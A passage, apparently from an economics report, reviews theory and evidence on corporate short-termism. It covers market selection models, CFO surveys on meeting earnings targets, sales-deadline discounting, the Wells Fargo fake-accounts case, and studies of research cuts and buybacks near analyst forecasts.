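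Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. Each sells 30 units at $40 and earns $900 before fixed costs, and neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 40 units, and each extra unit lowers the price by $1, the price falls to $30. That firm then earns $800, and the other earns $600. If each has fixed costs of $700, the firm that gave up $100 of profit to expand can still cover them, while the firm that was maximizing its profit loses money.

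This requires market power, meaning that one firm's decisions can affect the price. In a market with thousands of small sellers, a firm that produced too much would hurt only itself. But where a few firms dominate, we can't infer from a firm's survival that it chose the most profitable policy, either for this year or for the long run.

### Why the longest-lived firms may not be the most valuable

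A firm that maximizes its value may fail even without an aggressive rival. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied firms whose earnings vary randomly around a positive average. Each firm adds its earnings to a reserve, pays some of the reserve out to its owners, and fails if the reserve falls to zero. Dutta and Radner defined maximizing profit as maximizing the expected present value of these payments.

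A larger reserve protects the firm against losses, but it also makes the owners wait for their money. Each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before, so above a certain level the owners do better to take the money out. A firm that maximizes their payments therefore never lets its reserve rise above that level, which makes it certain that a long enough run of losses will eventually use up the reserve and the firm will fail.

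A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can let its reserve grow without limit. If its average earnings are m a year, their variance is s, its payments are w a year and its starting reserve is y, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s]

as long as w is less than m.

For example, let average earnings be $1 million a year with a standard deviation of $2 million, and let the discount rate be 10%. Dutta and Radner's formulas then give a best maximum reserve of about $5.7 million. Three firms that start with that amount but pay their owners differently would compare as follows:

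| What the firm pays its owners | Value to the owners | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $5.7 million | $10.0 million | 0% |
| $0.9 million a year | $6.9 million | 25% |
| $0.75 million a year | $6.1 million | 51% |

The first firm is worth the most and lasts about 28 years on average. The other two give up part of their value for a chance to last forever. They aren't short-termist, since they pay their owners too slowly. But after a few centuries, all the surviving firms would be ones that hadn't maximized their value.

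In the example, investors who want a return of 10% would fund all three kinds of firm, not only the first, because the other two are also worth more than the $5.7 million they start with. Dutta and Radner found that competition for funds forces firms to maximize profit only if even profit-maximizing firms can offer investors no more than the market return. If some firms are more productive than others, the better ones can earn less than their maximum profit and still offer that return, even if rivals can copy them after a delay. As new firms keep arriving, the number of cautious firms that survive keeps growing, and the share of firms that maximize profit falls towards zero.

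The result depends on how hard it is to rescue a firm. If investors would always refill the reserve, a profit-maximizing firm could continue forever. Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue may cost more than the last, until the owners prefer to close the firm. They also accept that the threat of a takeover could stop managers from building very large reserves. When they began adding product-market competition to the model, they found that profit-maximizing firms could either survive or fail.

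### When patience wins

Blume and Easley's model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) gives a result more favourable to Friedman. In the model, each firm has one owner, nobody can borrow or invest in another firm, and firms grow only by reinvesting their revenue. There are no random losses, and owners foresee future prices correctly. If the owners are equally patient, a firm that consistently earns the highest return drives out the others.

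If owners aren't equally patient, the outcome depends on the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, the value the owner places today on a benefit a year from now. In Blume and Easley's examples, owners reinvest a fraction of their revenue equal to their discount factor. Suppose one owner has a discount factor of 0.95 and gets back $1.06 for each dollar invested, while another has a discount factor of 0.90 and gets back $1.10. The first firm grows by 0.7% a year (0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007) and the second shrinks by 1% (0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99). If the firms started at the same size and those returns lasted, the patient owner's firm would be more than five times as large after a century, despite being less efficient.

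This is some of the best theoretical support for the view that competition favours firms that plan for the long run. But patience here means reinvesting more of the revenue, and every investment pays off in the next period, so the patient owner never has to get through several years of losses, unlike the investing firm in the earlier example.

Blume and Easley also found that competition can remove the most efficient firms. In one of their simulations, four firms make two products, x and y, from the same input. All of them try to earn the highest return they can:

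| Firm | Units of x per unit of input | Units of y per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 1 and 2 could together produce more of both products than either firm 3 or firm 4. If they divided the input so that firm 1 used 90% of it, they would make about 0.91 units of x and 0.19 of y per unit of input, compared with firm 3's 0.90 and 0.15. But if customers want the two products in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, there is too much x when firm 1 grows too large. The price of x collapses and firm 1 loses much of its capital. Firm 2 then grows too large, and the same happens with y. If customers are unwilling enough to substitute one product for the other, only firms 3 and 4 survive these swings. In another simulation, a newcomer with firm 1's better technology entered a market where firms 3 and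 4 were already established. It lost all its capital, even when it started with a third of the industry's capital.

The simulations show that this is possible but don't show that it is common. If firms 1 and 2 merged, they could divide their capital sensibly and drive out the others. Still, the results support the economist Tjalling Koopmans's earlier objection to Friedman that economists who believe that firms maximize profits because of selection should build their theories on selection itself.

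### Outside finance and patient buyers

In the earlier two-firm example, the investing firm was only $1 million short in the third year and would have made $7 million in the fourth. Anyone who understood the project would gladly lend the money. But lenders would see a firm that had been losing $2 million a year, and a badly run firm could look the same. With outside finance, the firm's survival depends less on its own cash and more on what investors believe about it. Investors may not be able to recognise a good investment, which is the problem Stein described.

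Blume and Easley also added investors to their model. If all investors forecast profits correctly, nobody funds a badly run firm, so competition has none to eliminate. If investors disagree, some of them may fund badly run firms, which disappear only if the mistaken investors lose their wealth. Blume and Easley gave examples in which those investors grow richer instead. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they found that markets favour investors with more accurate beliefs if all investors are equally patient and can trade on every possible future event. This result may not hold if they can't trade on every event, and a more patient investor can sometimes outlast a more accurate one.

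Defenders of markets can reply that a patient investor would profit by correcting short-termism. At a 10% discount rate, the firm that didn't invest is worth $20 million, not counting its cash, and would be worth $47.6 million with the new product. A patient buyer could offer its shareholders $30 million for the business and still gain $17.6 million. Alternatively, a patient investor could ensure the investing firm started with $9 million in cash, enough to last three years even if its rival cut its price.

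A takeover would work for a neglected project that outsiders can evaluate, if the buyer has enough money to cover the years of low profits. It would work less well for hidden investments, such as extra service for existing customers, because a buyer may have as much trouble seeing them as shareholders do. Shareholders who expect the firm to improve may also refuse to sell unless the price includes the improvement. Dutta and Radner mention other costs, such as fighting for control and losing the current managers' knowledge. If these costs came to $15 million, a firm could waste up to $15 million of its value through short-termism before a takeover was worthwhile.

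### Which factories survive

Studies of business survival usually don't measure managers' time horizons, but they can show what kinds of business stay open. Many measured a factory's productivity by its revenue, because records rarely include prices. A factory can therefore look productive because it makes more from the same inputs or because it charges more.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated these two explanations using US census data on factories that made 11 fairly uniform products, including ready-mixed concrete, bread and petrol. The more efficient factories tended to charge lower prices. Factories were more likely to stay open if they were efficient or if demand for their products was strong, and demand mattered more. The market therefore selected for profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency. A firm that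 stops investing in efficiency does increase its risk of closing, but an inefficient factory can outlast a more efficient one if it has loyal customers.

Loyal customers may be the result of a long-term investment. *The Slow Growth of New Plants* (2016), by the same three economists, found that new factories stayed smaller than established ones because of weaker demand, not lower productivity. The new factories built up demand largely through their own past sales, so a new factory has a reason to charge low prices at first. As in the two-firm example, it needs enough money to survive until the low prices pay off.

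Selection may also have become weaker. Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and colleagues found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that employment at American businesses had become less responsive to their productivity in recent decades. If productive firms now take longer to outgrow the others, a firm that has fallen behind by neglecting good investments can probably survive longer too.

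## How managers respond to targets: surveys, experiments and sales records

Theory can explain why a manager might give up a good project to reach a target, and why rivals might not punish the firm for it. To find out whether managers do this, researchers have surveyed them, tested them in experiments and studied what sales staff do as a deadline approaches.

### What finance chiefs say they would do

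For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 senior executives. The online survey drew 267 replies, a response rate of 8.4%, and another 134 executives filled in a paper copy at a conference in New York in November 2003. Most of the results come from 312 public companies, which tended to be larger and more profitable than the average listed firm.

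One question described a company that seems likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Executives said whether their own company might take various steps, all within accounting rules:

| Step | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% | 11.2% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% | 23.5% |
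| Record revenue this quarter instead of next, if either is justified | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% | 50.5% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% | 78.2% |

The 79.9% figure is weaker evidence of short-termism than it looks, because an executive who agreed might have been thinking of cutting wasteful advertising. The 55.3% figure is stronger evidence because that question included a loss of value, though only a small one.

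The executives clearly preferred real earnings management to accrual manipulation. One explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. However, the survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

Another question was more precise. A company's cost of capital, the return its investors require, is 12%, and it can start a project of ordinary risk that returns 16%. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Executives estimated the probability that their company would go ahead in four situations:

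| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally valuable in all four situations, but the probability of going ahead falls by 21 percentage points once the project would make the company miss the forecast. The figures are averages of the executives' estimates, so they don't mean that 41% of companies would turn the project down at that point. When the project would take earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, 18% of executives were certain that their company would go ahead and 10% were certain that it wouldn't.

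A company heading for $1.40 will miss the forecast badly whatever it does, so wanting to meet the forecast can't explain why the probability of investing stays so low. Only 12% of executives thought their company would be more willing to invest at $1.40 than at $1.80. This result fits Stein's model, in which every extra cent of earnings affects the share price, better than the idea that managers care only about reaching a threshold. Executives may also have assumed that a company with such poor earnings would be short of cash.

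The executives couldn't tell how much value was at stake because they didn't know how long the project would last. If it cost $10 million and all its returns came after one year, its net present value would be about $0.4 million. If the returns came in equal amounts over ten years, it would be about $1.7 million.

### Why they want to reach the target

About 86% of the executives agreed that meeting earnings targets builds credibility with investors, 82% that it supports the share price, and 77% that it helps the management team's reputation. Only 40% thought it helped employees earn bonuses. In the interviews, executives mentioned career concerns more often than that year's pay. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one told Graham and colleagues.

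Several CFOs assumed that every company manages its earnings and that a healthy one can always find a few more cents a share. If investors believe this too, they will treat even a small miss as a sign of serious hidden problems. Each company then has to find the extra cents just to avoid looking worse than it is, as in Holmström's model of signal-jamming.

In the survey, 59% of executives at private companies agreed that they might delay a valuable project, compared with 55% at public companies. This suggests that the stock market may not be the main source of pressure, but the comparison is rough because the survey included only 46 private companies. Private companies may face similar pressure from their banks. Of their executives, 70% thought that meeting earnings targets helped them avoid breaking the terms of their loans, compared with 27% at public companies.

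Most executives also said they would sacrifice some of their firm's value to avoid a "bumpy earnings path": 52% would give up a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. One company that unexpectedly gained $400 million on a sale bought financial contracts that let it report $40 million in each of the next ten quarters instead, although the contracts cost money and did nothing for the business.

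### What the answers can't prove

Graham and colleagues suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, since executives are usually reluctant to admit to destroying value. But most of these executives didn't think they were doing anything wrong. They saw a small sacrifice as a lesser evil than the turmoil that would follow a missed target. If a miss would frighten lenders or customers, delaying a project might even be in the owners' interest.

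The researchers also acknowledge that executives' beliefs may not match their actions, that executives may repeat what they learned at business school, and that those who replied may not be typical. They found no important differences between early and late replies, which is mildly reassuring but weak evidence about the large majority who never replied.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal claim in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies destroy more value by striving to hit earnings targets than investors lost in recent high-profile frauds. The survey answers can't establish this on their own, because executives described their sacrifices as small, moderate or large, which can't be added up in dollars, and didn't report how often they had made them.

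People may be franker about other companies than about their own. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Earnings Quality*, therefore asked CFOs how common it was for firms to misrepresent their performance without breaking accounting rules. The 169 CFOs of public companies who replied in late 2011 estimated that about 20% of firms do this in any given period, typically by about 10% of earnings per share. They thought 60% of this misrepresentation overstated profits and 40% understated them. A firm might understate its profits in a good year so that it can report higher profits in a bad one.

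These two estimates are informed guesses from a survey with a response rate of only 5.4%. They don't measure short-termism directly, because they include accrual manipulation. *The Misrepresentation of Earnings* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2016) gives the same two estimates from nearly 400 CFOs. These are probably the same responses rather than independent confirmation, because the 2011 survey had 375 replies from public and private companies combined.

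### Hurdle rates and the cost of capital

A firm's hurdle rate also indicates how much it values the future. In the autumn of 1990, Poterba and Summers asked the chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies what rates they used, and published the results in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995). They report that foreign rivals had gained ground during the 1980s, as imports rose from less than 15% of the American market for capital goods to nearly 40%.

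The average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation. At 5% inflation, a firm using that rate would reject any project returning less than about 17.8% before adjusting for inflation. The average was distinctly higher than shareholders' returns over the previous half-century, and much higher than lenders' returns. The chief executives also believed American firms had shorter time horizons than their main competitors in Europe and Asia.

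A high hurdle rate reduces the present value of distant returns most. Raising the rate from 7% to 12.2% lowers the value of $100 due in one year from about $93 to $89, but it lowers the value of $100 due in ten years from $51 to $32. A firm that uses the higher rate will therefore reject many long projects while still accepting most short ones.

Firms may have good reasons to set hurdle rates above their cost of capital. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a set of research slides, lists several from earlier work: a high hurdle rate can discipline a company's divisions, stop managers from building empires, and spare the company from estimating its cost of capital exactly. For example, if division heads exaggerate their forecasts by five percentage points, a firm that wants a true return of 10% should require a forecast of 15%. The software company Intuit has used a hurdle rate of 15% with a cost of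 capital of about 9 to 9.5%, but those figures alone don't show whether it was short-termist or just sceptical of its own forecasts.

According to the same slides, averages from earlier surveys aren't comparable with each other, so they can't show whether hurdle rates have risen or fallen. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, avoided this problem by tracking the rates that companies mention in conference calls with investors. NBER's summary of the research, *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, reports that firms change their discount rate by only 0.25 percentage points for each one-point change in their cost of capital, whereas textbooks assume the two move one for one. The response is close to zero over one or two years and reaches about 0.6 points after 12 years or more.

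Suppose a firm with a discount rate of 15% sees its cost of capital fall from 10% to 8%. If it responds like the average firm, it will lower its discount rate to 14.5%, and the gap between the two rates will grow from 5 to 6.5 percentage points. After 12 years the gap will still be about 5.8 points. The firm will turn down projects that have become worth doing, although nobody at the firm has become less patient or is trying to meet a quarterly target.

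Gormsen and Huber found that the average gap grew substantially over recent decades as the cost of capital fell, and that firms with larger gaps later invested less. They argue that this can explain why investment has been low relative to the high prices of shares and other assets. Differences in market power and risk help explain which firms had large gaps. A firm with little competition can keep rejecting good projects for years. These findings are better evidence of lost investment than the executives' answers about hypothetical projects, but much of the cause seems to be slow adjustment rather than a preference for near-term profit.

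### Experiments with managers

In an experiment, researchers control the projects that managers choose between, so they know whether a rejected project was a good one. Sanjeev Bhojraj and Robert Libby (2005) gave experienced financial managers a choice between projects in which near-term earnings could conflict with total cash flow, and asked some of them to imagine that their company was about to issue new shares. Graham and colleagues summarise the result as showing that managers facing a share issue chose projects they believed would maximize short-term earnings and the share price rather than total cash flow. Stein's model predicts this choice.

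Bhojraj and Libby also examined how reporting frequency could create such a conflict. Suppose project A loses $2 million in the first quarter and earns $6 million in the second, while project B earns $1 million and then $2 million. In a half-yearly report, A looks better, with $4 million against $3 million. In the first quarterly report it looks much worse, so a manager who needs a high share price in that quarter will choose B. With other patterns of earnings, quarterly reports would create no conflict. The experiment supports the mechanism but can't show how often real projects have earnings patterns that create the conflict, or what managers would do with their own jobs at stake.

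Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler (2012) studied surrogation, in which people lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it is meant to capture. For example, a company that wants loyal customers might measure loyalty with a satisfaction score. A manager who surrogates starts to treat a high score as the goal, even when something else would do more for loyalty.

In their experiments, participants playing managers were more likely to surrogate if their pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy. Paying them on several measures of the same strategy reduced the problem. In 2013 the same three researchers reported that people also surrogated less if they had helped choose the strategy, but this was an extension of their own work, not an independent replication.

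Surrogation changes what a firm needs to do about a bad target. If a manager chases the satisfaction score only for the bonus, removing the bonus should solve the problem, but a manager who has come to believe that the score *is* loyalty may keep chasing it without any reward.

### Discounts before a deadline

Sales records show what people did when their own pay was at stake. Many companies pay salespeople and executives based on results within a fiscal year, the 12 months a company uses for its accounts. Paul Oyer (1998) found that American manufacturers sold more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Companies in the same industry often end their fiscal years in different months, so he could separate this pattern from seasonal demand, such as Christmas shopping.

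The pattern Oyer found may not have cost companies much. If a customer pays the same price but orders in December instead of January, the manufacturer gets the same money a few weeks earlier. The loss becomes serious if salespeople cut the price to get the order in time.

Ian Larkin (2014) measured this loss at a large seller of business software, where the commission rate rose with the amount sold in a quarter. To see why that matters, suppose a salesperson earns 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. They have already sold $1 million when a customer offers to buy software worth $500,000, either now at a 20% discount or next quarter at full price:

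| | Sell now at a discount | Sell next quarter at full price |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Salesperson earns | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Company keeps | $340,000 | $475,000 |

Assuming that next quarter's commission starts again at 5%, the salesperson gains $35,000 by selling now and the company loses $135,000. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. He estimated that this mispricing cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue.

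The sales records are stronger evidence than any of the survey answers because they come from real contracts and allow the damage to be estimated. But they come from one company, and the estimate covers only the cost of the commission scheme. If the scheme also made salespeople work harder or attracted better ones, the company may still have been right to use it. The salespeople were also responding to their own pay, so we can't infer from their behaviour how a chief executive would treat a ten-year research programme.

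### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Sales targets at the American bank Wells Fargo led to widespread fraud. The bank's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Its managers wanted each household to have eight products, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, and branch staff had sales goals to match. The number of products was a proxy for a long and profitable customer relationship.

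Many Wells Fargo employees couldn't meet their sales goals honestly. According to a September 2016 consent order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, they opened accounts without customers' permission and moved customers' money into them to make them look active. They also ordered debit cards nobody had asked for and signed customers up for online banking with false email addresses. The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to about 3.5 million.

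This looked like success to senior managers and investors. Wells Fargo regularly published the average number of products per household, which rose to just over six, partly because of unused accounts. A report by the bank's independent directors in April 2017 found that the quality of new accounts had declined as the sales goals became harder to meet. The head of the retail bank and her colleagues nevertheless blamed misconduct on individual employees rather than the goals. The bank fired about 5,300 people over roughly five years, but the board learned that number only from the 2016 settlement, according to the report.

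Customers didn't stop the practice sooner partly because most of them had little reason to notice it. According to the regulator's order, about 85,000 unauthorised deposit accounts incurred roughly $2 million in fees, or about $24 each. Nearly 95% of the suspect accounts had no fees. Even customers who noticed might have got their money back and stayed, because changing banks is inconvenient.

Rivals had little chance to stop the false accounts at Wells Fargo either. They could offer better service, but they couldn't see which accounts were false, and few customers were looking for a new bank because of them. A rival that compared itself with Wells Fargo's published figures might even have concluded that it should push its own staff harder. The pressure for change came instead from the *Los Angeles Times*, which reported on the bank's sales culture in 2013, and from the Los Angeles city attorney,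 who sued in 2015.

The accounts eventually cost Wells Fargo far more than it could have earned from them. It agreed to pay $185 million in penalties in 2016, and $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2018 the Federal Reserve prohibited the bank from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017, and didn't remove the limit until June 2025.

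## What firms do when earnings fall close to the forecast

Most of the finance executives whom Graham and colleagues surveyed said their company might cut research or similar spending to reach an earnings target. If companies often do so, the effect should be visible in their published profits. By luck alone, about as many firms would narrowly miss the analysts' forecast as narrowly beat it. But if firms that are about to miss can find a little extra profit, too few results will fall just below the forecast and too many on it or just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching.

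Terry found that American firms' profits from 2003 to 2018 were about 1.8 times as likely to land within 10% above the forecast as within 10% below it. In *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism*, Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023) found that in 11% of American firms' quarterly results from 1990 to 2018, profit exceeded the forecast by less than 0.01% of the firm's assets. For a firm with $1 billion of assets, that is less than $100,000.

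Bunching shows that managers care about the forecast, but it doesn't show how they reach it. They might only adjust accounting estimates or persuade analysts to lower their forecasts during the year. To find out whether managers also cut investment, Terry used forecasts from the start of the fiscal year and compared firms that just met them with firms that just missed.

### Research, patents and pay on either side of the forecast

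Terry's final sample covers about 1,500 public firms from 1990 to 2018. Most are large, and together they did about half of all American research and development in 2018.

| Outcome | Firms that just met the forecast, compared with firms that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | 2.0 points lower, but statistically unclear |
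| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23% lower |
| Pay of the chief executive and finance chief | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that they leave within a year | 2.8 points lower (the average is 12.3%) |

The gap in research spending is wider than the 2.5 points Terry reported from data up to 2010. The contrast with equipment again fits the accounting rules, but the equipment estimate is imprecise. The true figure could plausibly range from a 5-point fall to a 1-point rise, so firms may have cut equipment as much as research.

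The fall in the number of patents helps to rule out the possibility that firms merely relabelled their research spending. Terry also found declines in the market value of new patents and in citations to them, though these estimates are less certain than the fall in numbers. Firms can also cut real research quickly, because managers can reduce spending on materials, specialised equipment and facilities without dismissing scientists. In 2008 these made up about 40% of American companies' research budgets.

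The figures on pay and departures suggest that executives have good reason to fear narrowly missing the forecast. Terry based these figures on the forecast from shortly before the earnings announcement.

### What the gaps can and can't measure

Terry warns against reading the gaps as the causal effect of meeting a forecast. Firms can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on, and the gaps are evidence of that choice.

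Suppose 200 firms are heading for profits close to the forecast, 100 just below it and 100 just above. All of them plan the same growth in research, but 28 of the firms below reduce theirs by 20 percentage points and reach the forecast. As a result, 128 firms meet the forecast and 72 miss it, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. Average research growth is 4.4 points lower among the firms that met the forecast than among those that missed, because 28 of the 128 cut theirs by 20 points and the other 100 cut nothing. These invented numbers match Terry's figures for both bunching and research, although other combinations would too.

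The gap can also shrink when more firms make cuts. Suppose ten of the 72 firms that missed the forecast had also reduced their research growth by 20 points, but fell short because of an unexpected year-end loss. The gap would fall from 4.4 points to 1.6, because cuts would now lower the average on both sides of the forecast. We therefore can't estimate the total loss of research by adding up the gaps.

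A firm can do well later even if its cuts were harmful. In Terry's model, firms with stronger businesses have larger research budgets, so they can reach the forecast with a proportionately smaller cut. They are therefore overrepresented among firms that just meet it, and their later revenue and profits are higher despite the cuts.

### Why a board might want its managers under pressure

Terry built a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. Managers in the model tend to spend too much on research because a bigger programme brings them prestige and a bigger firm to run.

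In the simplest version, the owners want the firm to spend on research until the last dollar returns one dollar of future profit, measured in today's money. The manager gets a private benefit, φ, from each dollar spent, so the manager would keep spending until the last dollar returns only 1 − φ dollars.

The board can offset this with a penalty, θ, for missing the forecast. Each extra dollar of research lowers this year's profit and so raises the probability of a miss by a small amount, f. The manager now stops when the last dollar brings back

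1 − φ + θf

The board gets the amount of research that is best for the owners by choosing θ so that θf = φ. For example, suppose an extra $1 million of research gives the manager a private benefit worth $90,000 and raises the chance of a miss by 3 percentage points. A penalty worth $3 million for a miss would exactly offset that benefit, since 3% of $3 million is $90,000. These amounts assume that the manager otherwise values a dollar of the firm's money at a dollar. Analysts understand the manager's incentives and forecast accordingly, so they are not misled.

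In the full model, managers learn about most accidental changes in profit before analysts do. When managers see that profit will be close to the forecast, they cut research sharply to reach it. These cuts waste good projects, so boards choose a milder penalty than they otherwise would.

Terry estimated the model from the behaviour of about 2,500 firms after 2002. He found that managers get a private benefit of about 9 cents per dollar of research, and that pressure to meet forecasts offsets about 2.4 cents of it. In the simple version of the model, these estimates imply that managers spend about 13% more on research than is best for the owners, and would spend about 18% more without the pressure. Removing the pressure would lower the average firm's value by about 1.25%, which is $189 million for the mean firm but only $34 million for the median one.

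The finding that pressure benefits owners follows largely from the model's assumptions, because boards choose the penalty that makes their firms most valuable and can choose none. The data mainly determine the size of the benefit. If managers naturally invested too little instead of too much, the same pressure would make the firm less valuable. Terry accepts that some of the pressure may come from the stock market and from investors' limited information, as in Stein's model.

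### How owners can gain while the economy loses

Research often benefits people who don't pay for it. Other firms build on a discovery, and customers may pay less for a new product than it is worth to them.

With Terry's estimates, a manager under no pressure would approve a project that costs $10 million and brings the firm $9.2 million in present value, because the prestige makes up for the loss. A manager under pressure would reject it. If the project would also bring other firms and customers $3 million, rejecting it leaves the owners $0.8 million better off but society as a whole $2.2 million worse off, even though the board has done its job properly.

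In Terry's model, the economy grows by 2% a year when firms are under pressure to meet earnings forecasts, and would grow by about 2.05% without that pressure. After five years, output would be about 0.25% higher. The benefit to households would be worth about as much as an extra 1.1% of consumption every year.

Terry also estimated a dozen variants of the model, in which this benefit ranges from about 0.4% to 1.5%. One variant tests the objection that managers who know which projects are weak will cut those first. It halves the benefit to about 0.55% but doesn't remove it, because firms with better projects also have larger budgets to cut.

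The model matches the bunching fairly well but fits some other facts poorly. For example, the correlation between sales growth and research growth is 0.67 in the model but 0.17 in the data. The estimates are therefore better treated as a guide to what the effect could be than as a measurement of it.

### Overproduction and higher prices

Companies can also reach a target by changing what they produce or charge. Sugata Roychowdhury (2006) studied firms that narrowly avoided reporting an annual loss. He found signs that they had offered discounts to bring sales forward, cut discretionary spending and produced more than they could sell.

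Overproduction raises reported profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over every unit it makes, including unsold ones. Suppose a firm has fixed factory costs of $1 million a year and sells 100,000 units. If it makes only those units, it deducts the whole $1 million from this year's profit. If it makes 125,000, each unit's share of the fixed costs falls from $10 to $8. The firm then deducts only $800,000 and records the other $200,000 as part of the value of its unsold stock. Reported profit is $200,000 higher, although the firm has spent money on materials and storage for goods it may not be able to sell.

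Stein's theory predicts a less visible sacrifice, in which managers raise prices too early and lose future customers. Errico and colleagues looked for it by comparing markups, meaning prices relative to costs, at about 2,200 American firms. Markup growth was 0.8 percentage points higher at firms that just met the quarterly forecast than at firms that just missed it. The median change in a firm's markup from one quarter to the next was about 3.3%.

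However, Errico and colleagues estimated markups from sales and costs in the accounts, not from actual prices, so accounting choices such as overproduction could explain part of the gap. Like Terry, they say the gap doesn't show a causal effect.

They also built a model similar to Terry's, in which targets stop managers from charging too little. It implies that the pressure raises markups by about 8%, costs consumers the equivalent of 4% of their consumption, and lowers the total value of the stock market by about 9%. In Terry's model, by contrast, the pressure makes firms more valuable. Similar evidence of bunching can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether shareholders benefit, depending on what the model assumes managers sacrifice to meet the targets.

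### When a chief executive's shares vest

Other researchers have looked for differences in pressure that arise before anyone knows how close a firm's earnings will be to the forecast. Companies often give executives shares that they can't sell until the shares "vest" several years later.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) used these vesting dates to test whether managers invest less when they are about to sell. The dates usually follow from grants the board made years earlier, so they are unlikely to depend on the quality of the firm's current projects. Firms invested less when more of the chief executive's shares were vesting. This supports the part of Stein's theory in which the hurdle rate rises with the fraction of shares a manager will soon sell.

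Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) found that such decisions cost shareholders money in the long run. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, describe those losses as economically modest. Fang worked on all three papers, so one of the researchers who found the losses also describes them as modest.

### Buybacks and better patents

A company can raise its earnings per share without earning more by buying back its own shares. Suppose it is heading for a profit of $99.5 million on 100 million shares, or 99.5 cents a share, and analysts expect $1. If it buys and cancels half a million shares at $20 each, it divides the same profit among 99.5 million shares and reports exactly $1 a share. Leaving aside lost interest, the extra half cent a share costs $10 million in cash, which the company can't then invest.

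Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016) calculated what each firm's earnings per share would have been without any buyback, then compared firms that would have narrowly missed the forecast with firms that would have narrowly met it. This avoids a problem with Terry's comparison, because a firm that reached the forecast through a buyback still counts as one that would have missed. The firms that would have missed bought back more shares and then, on average, spent less on research, equipment and staff.

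*Innovation Under Pressure* (Almeida, Fos and colleagues, 2024) used the same comparison to study patents. Over the next four quarters, the firms under pressure spent less on research in total but produced more patents, and these were more valuable and more widely cited. Their lower research spending is therefore not clear evidence of short-termism.

The explanation seems to lie in which firms made the cuts. Firms that had previously produced few patents for what they spent on research tended to reduce it. Firms with a better record didn't cut theirs on average, and they accounted for all the improvement. Firms under pressure also hired more researchers and obtained a larger share of their patents in fields new to them. This fits Jensen's view that pressure reduces waste.

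The comparison gives a causal estimate only if nothing else changes abruptly at the same threshold. Almeida and colleagues checked two of the most likely problems and found no jump in accrual manipulation or in research cuts made to reach the target. The results may not apply to every industry, because the gains were concentrated in those where innovation is quick, such as computer storage drives, rather than slow, such as drugs. Four quarters is also a short time to start a research project and obtain a patent, so part of the improvement may come from better choices among projects already under way.

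These findings don't directly contradict the 23% fall in patents that Terry found. He grouped firms by the profit they finally reported, so those that just met the forecast include firms that cut research to do so. Almeida and colleagues grouped firms by how much they needed a buyback. A firm that needs cash for a buyback can still choose which projects to drop, and some firms apparently chose well.

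### Research cuts as a signal of strength

Aghamolla and colleagues argue that a firm can signal its health to investors by cutting good research. Suppose two firms' share prices fall by 20%. One firm has permanently lost customers, while the other is healthy and its price has fallen for unrelated reasons. Investors can't tell which is which. The healthy firm can reach its earnings forecast by cutting $5 million of research, but the weak one would have to cut $30 million. If only the healthy firm finds the cut worthwhile, investors can infer that a firm that reaches its forecast is probably healthy.

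The healthy firm still gives up worthwhile research, but investors learn something from that decision, unlike in Stein's 1989 model.

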